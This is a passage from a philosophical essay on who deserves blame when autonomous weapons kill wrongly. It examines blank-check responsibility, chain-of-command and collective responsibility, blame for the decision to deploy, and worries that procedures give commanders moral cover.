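Even when the weapon uses a neural network, Arkin's records can show who approved it, what the tests found and who read the results. That is enough to justify blaming a commander who ignored a bad result. But if careful tests gave no sign of the mistake, the records will show that everyone did their job, and no one is at fault just because they signed.

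### Whether a promise can supply the blame

In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) think a person can become morally responsible for what an autonomous weapon does by agreeing to be. They accept Sparrow's case as he describes it, and say Arkin's advisor misses the point because it avoids the problem by limiting what the weapon may choose. Under their proposal, "blank check" responsibility, a president or general would agree in advance, as a condition of holding office, to take the blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do. The agreement would be enough, even if nothing else connected that person to the killing. They don't endorse the weapons, and they add that nobody should use them if nobody is willing to sign.

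Guaranteeing a loan works in a similar way. Suppose Anna guarantees the loan for her brother's bakery, and the bakery fails because the council closes the street for a year. Anna owes the bank the money because she promised to pay it. But the failure isn't her fault, and it would be strange for the bank manager to resent her as if she had ruined the business. She would deserve blame only for some further reason, such as hiding from the bank that her brother was gambling the money away.

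A commander's promise to accept responsibility for an autonomous weapon can create duties. He may have to explain his decision to the victims' families, give evidence to an inquiry and perhaps resign, even if he was careful. But whether he deserves blame depends on whether he was at fault, not on what he promised. The promise doesn't give him any knowledge of what the weapon will do or any control over it.

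Someone who signs for a weapon can still become blameworthy indirectly, if signing gives him a duty that he then neglects. Accepting responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does, when he doesn't understand the weapon, may itself be reckless. In both cases, though, he is to blame for something he did or failed to do.

The comparison with a loan fails in three ways. The bank can get its money back, but punishment can't bring back a dead relative, and punishing a blameless volunteer wouldn't give the family justice. The bank also agreed to accept Anna as guarantor, but the people on the road weren't asked to agree to anything. Champagne and Tonkens compare their proposal to informed consent in medical research, but a volunteer in a trial accepts risks mainly to herself, and the commander accepts them on behalf of strangers. Finally, the commander sends the weapon, whereas Anna doesn't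 run the bakery, so the comparison makes him look less involved than he is.

Kiener (2025) defends strict moral answerability, a form of responsibility that fits these duties better than blame does. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own doesn't deserve blame, but he would seem callous if he drove on as though it had nothing to do with him. Kiener also argues that taking responsibility could be a "normative power", an ability to change what we owe one another by declaring it. Consent is a familiar example because it makes permissible something that would otherwise be wrong.

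If this is right, explicitly accepting responsibility could meet part of Sparrow's demand, because the victim's relatives would know whom to ask for an explanation. The answer might still disappoint them, because the commander can say why he launched the weapon, but if a neural network chose the target, he may not be able to say why it chose the victim.

### Responsibility along the chain of command

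Some philosophers think Sparrow is wrong to consider the programmer and the commander separately. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among many people. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, develops the same idea from the case of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed her parents and her six-year-old sister.

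Green was fully to blame, but Schieman thinks Green's leaders were too. The army had waived his criminal record to let him enlist. He had told his battalion commander, a chaplain and a psychiatrist that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and on a medical form he had listed killing them as his only interest. Even so, he stayed in the field with a weapon. Blaming his leaders doesn't reduce his share, because they are to blame for something else. They left an armed man among civilians when they had every reason to think he couldn't tell civilians from enemies.

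Schieman argues that a commander has the same duty with a machine that can kill but can't make moral judgements. The commander must find out what it can't do and keep it out of situations where that matters. The US Navy did something like this with Captor, a sea mine from the late 1970s that launched a torpedo when it classified a sound as a Soviet submarine. Captor could not judge whether an attack was justified, so commanders had to control when and where the navy laid it.

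Sparrow objects that this is unfair to commanders, who would take the blame for choices they didn't control. Schieman replies "so much the worse for fairness", because command has always been a heavy burden and only commanders can make sure the killing stays within the laws of war. That reply concedes too much, because accepting unfair blame as a burden doesn't make it deserved. Schieman has a better reply in the Captor example, which is that a commander controls a great deal even when he doesn't control the final choice. He can fairly be blamed for using that control badly.

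But Green's leaders had plenty of warning. Schieman admits that the hardest case is a machine that seems to behave intelligently and sensibly but has an unnoticed gap in its moral sensitivity. A commander who has doubts about a weapon can restrict where it goes. If good tests gave him no reason for doubt, Green's case is no longer a useful guide.

### Collective responsibility

Miller explains more precisely how a group can be responsible. On his account, people act jointly when each does their part believing that together they will achieve a shared end. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. Analysts study video from a drone and conclude that he is, the commander gives the order, and the operator fires. The operator wouldn't fire without the analysts' conclusion, and the analysts wouldn't report it unless they expected someone to act on it. Each person is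 responsible for their own action, and all of them are jointly responsible for the death. Miller doesn't treat the group as a separate person who could take the blame instead of its members.

This suits a weapon that several people have signed for. The staff officer, the engineer, the commander and the operator in the valley all wanted to destroy enemy radars, and each relied on the others, so none of them can say that the strike was somebody else's action.

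However, their shared aim was to destroy a radar, and none of them aimed to kill patients. Being jointly responsible for the attack doesn't make them jointly to blame for a harm that none of them had reason to expect. Miller himself distinguishes responsibility from blameworthiness. His reply to the gap is that armed forces can redesign people's roles to create new duties. If the engineer and the map clerk had shared a duty to confirm the map's date on the morning of the mission, failing to do so would have been their joint fault. This is a practical way to prevent the next gap, but it can't make anyone blameworthy for the deaths that revealed the problem.

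Miller would also allow courts to hold a whole unit criminally liable for a very bad outcome to which many members contributed a little, with heavier penalties for commanders than for subordinates. That would suit a case in which ten people each ignored a small warning. It would be unjust to a member who had done the job properly, so the court would still need to know what each person did.

### Blame for the decision to deploy

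The simplest alternative is to ask who decided to use the weapon rather than who controlled its choice. Miller argues that leaders are morally responsible for unjust results if they deployed a weapon that they knew, or should have known, could cause great harm unpredictably. Designers, makers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, even argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

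This approach also works when supervision is only nominal. Miller describes a weapon that attacks a single target so fast that its operator, though physically able to press the override, couldn't make an informed decision to do so. He thinks such a weapon might be justified if the attacker would otherwise kill a huge number of civilians. The commanders who chose to use it would be responsible for the result, good or bad.

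One objection is that this blame is for taking a risk, not for the deaths. Suppose two commanders ignore the same alarming test report and send identical weapons over similar roads. One weapon kills a family and the other finds nothing. The commanders made the same choice, so it seems that they deserve the same blame and that nobody is to blame for the deaths in particular.

We have the same difficulty with two drunk drivers, only one of whom kills someone. They are equally reckless, and perhaps equally bad people. But it makes sense for the victim's family to blame that driver for the death, because he should have been trying to avoid killing anyone. The commander who ignored the report is in the same position.

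If the tests were thorough, the risk was small and the military reason was strong, neither commander deserves blame for the death. If the army then investigates it, compensates the family and changes how it uses the weapon, it would be more accurate to call the death an accident than a gap in responsibility, as Sparrow would. Frequent deaths of this kind are a serious moral problem, because after the first few the army knows about the risk and can't keep calling them unforeseen.

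### Moral cover or greater care

Even a well-designed procedure could make leaders less conscientious. Filler's 2026 chapter, *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, calls this danger a "moral car wash". Computer analysis, confidence scores and formal checks come between the leader and the killing, and the leader comes to see the attack as technically authorised rather than as a personal decision. Splitting the work into small steps adds to the danger, because everyone can feel like a technician. Filler also warns that senior leaders may plead ignorance and leave their juniors with the blame, which would put the operator in a moral crumple zone.

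Filler doesn't object to keeping records, which can provide the evidence needed to hold a commander to account. But an army could use perfect logs to reconstruct every decision and still never make anyone answer for one. To remedy this, Filler would require commanders to understand a system's blind spots and explain when it is reliable before they may delegate an attack to it. He also thinks it can be morally wrong for a commander to refuse a more accurate AI system and use an older method only to keep a clear conscience.

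Arkin and colleagues expect the opposite effect, that people will take more care once they know what they are accepting. Champagne and Tonkens also think it reasonable to assume that a commander who faces punishment will work hard to make sure the weapons work as they should. This is plausible if punishment is likely, but officers will soon notice if no one who signed has ever faced consequences. The officer most willing to accept responsibility for whatever a weapon does could also be the one who has thought least about what might go wrong.

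None of these works measures the effect it predicts. Filler argues from history, philosophy and naval custom. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking officers whether they would accept such responsibility, but didn't carry out the survey, and what Arkin's team expects remains untested. In the drone experiment by Faas, Uth and colleagues, the participants who felt least responsible made the best decisions, which is a reason for caution about both predictions.

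An army could test the two predictions by giving officers a set of simulated missions, some with an outdated map or a poor test result hidden in the file, and asking half of them to sign a personal acceptance of responsibility. If signing makes people careful, the officers who sign should find more of the faults. If signing makes people feel protected from blame, those officers should approve more of the doubtful missions and be quicker to say afterwards that they weren't to blame because they had followed the procedure. Both effects could appear at once if officers check everything the form mentions and ignore what it leaves out. A third group could write two sentences on why the attack was worth the risk to civilians, which is harder to do without thinking about those civilians.
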